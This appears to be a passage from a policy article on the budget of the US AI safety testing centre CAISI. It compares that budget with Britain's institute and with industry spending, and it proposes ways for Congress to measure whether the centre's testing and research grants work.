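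The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because the American government also pays for related work at the rest of NIST, its nuclear weapons laboratories and its intelligence agencies. Counting all of NIST's AI work raises the American figure to at least $55 million, which is still lower than Britain's.

CAISI mostly does its own testing, whereas the British institute also funds outside researchers. Its Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with £15 million, offers safety researchers grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with help from OpenAI, Microsoft and others, and the institute had chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries. Recipients can also get free computing and advice from the institute's scientists.

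The fund depends partly on companies' goodwill, as would the clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposed. American legislators could also put testers and grant-makers in one institution, but a single £27 million round would use up more than three years of CAISI's present budget.

### Seventy thousand to one

Sarah Myers West told the Senate Banking Committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion on data centres in 2026. That is about 70,000 times CAISI's yearly budget of $10 million.

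| Possible CAISI budget | Company spending for each dollar |
|---|---|
| $10 million (2026) | $70,000 |
| $20 million (Obernolte's bill) | $35,000 |
| $27 million (2027 request) | About $26,000 |
| $100 million (withdrawn amendment) | $7,000 |

The ratio is useful for answering anyone who says the country can't afford to test AI models, but it can't show how much testing the country needs. Most of the $700 billion pays for buildings, chips and power equipment, and doubling the number of data centres that run a model doesn't double the work of testing it. If the companies halved their construction next year, the ratio would halve too, even though their models might be more dangerous.

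Legislators can get a better estimate by adding up the cost of particular tasks. Suppose CAISI wants to test 12 models a year for four kinds of danger, which makes 48 tests. If each test takes three specialists two months, CAISI needs 24 full-time specialists. They would cost $9.6 million at $400,000 each, including benefits and office costs. Computing and outside experts might add $200,000 per test, or another $9.6 million. The total is just over $19 million, which would leave almost none of the money in Obernolte's bill for standards, interpretability or the other duties the committee added.

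These figures are invented, but CAISI could replace them with real ones so that members could see what the money would buy. Testing each model twice, once before release and once after the company adds safeguards, would bring the total to about $38 million. Investigating serious incidents would add to that. Obernolte's $100 million may well be right, but it needs an itemized list like this to justify it.

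The break-even method is little help in setting a budget. An extra $80 million a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.008 percentage points, a change too small for anyone to detect. It makes more sense to ask what CAISI would do with each additional $10 million. Early increases might pay for tests that nobody else carries out, while later ones might repeat work that companies or the British institute already do well.

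CAISI also couldn't spend $100 million sensibly at once. If half went on staff at $400,000 each, the centre would have to find 125 people, in a field where Kratsios says the government already struggles to hire. Congress could authorize a budget that rises each year and lift the limit on specially paid experts. If the centre failed to fill its posts, appropriators could slow the increases.

### Telling whether the money worked

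A year without a catastrophe wouldn't show that the money had prevented one, so legislators need evidence that can appear sooner. Obernolte's bill would require a yearly report to Congress on CAISI's budget, staffing gaps, goals and measures of success. The Commerce Department, which runs the centre, would write the report and could choose measures that are easy to meet. It could count completed evaluations, for example, even though one that finds an unknown fault is worth more than twenty quick ones that confirm what companies already know.

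To judge CAISI's testing, members could ask how many serious faults it found that the developer had missed, how many of those the developer fixed, and whether the fixes held on retesting. They could also ask how long each result took, since a warning that arrives two months after a model's release protects fewer people. If AI agents later break into a company in a way that CAISI had tested for and considered unlikely, CAISI needs to change its testing methods. The committees could require a confidential copy of every evaluation, so that members could check the work even if the director chose not to publish it.

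University grants take longer to evaluate, and the evaluation needs a fair comparison because a successful team might have done the same work with other funding. The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared scientists who narrowly won grants from the National Institutes of Health with those who narrowly missed out. In 2011 they reported that a standard grant led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, partly because many of the unsuccessful applicants found other funding. Safety researchers may have fewer alternatives, in which case a grant would make more difference.

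NSF could test this by choosing at random among safety proposals that reviewers rated about equally good, then following both the funded and unfunded teams. After three years, it could count how many of each group's methods other teams had reproduced, and how many developers or testers were using them on current models. The number of papers alone would be a poor measure, because a team can publish many papers on a method that fails on the models people use. A careful study showing that a popular safety method doesn't work should count as a success, since it would stop legislators from requiring companies to use that method.
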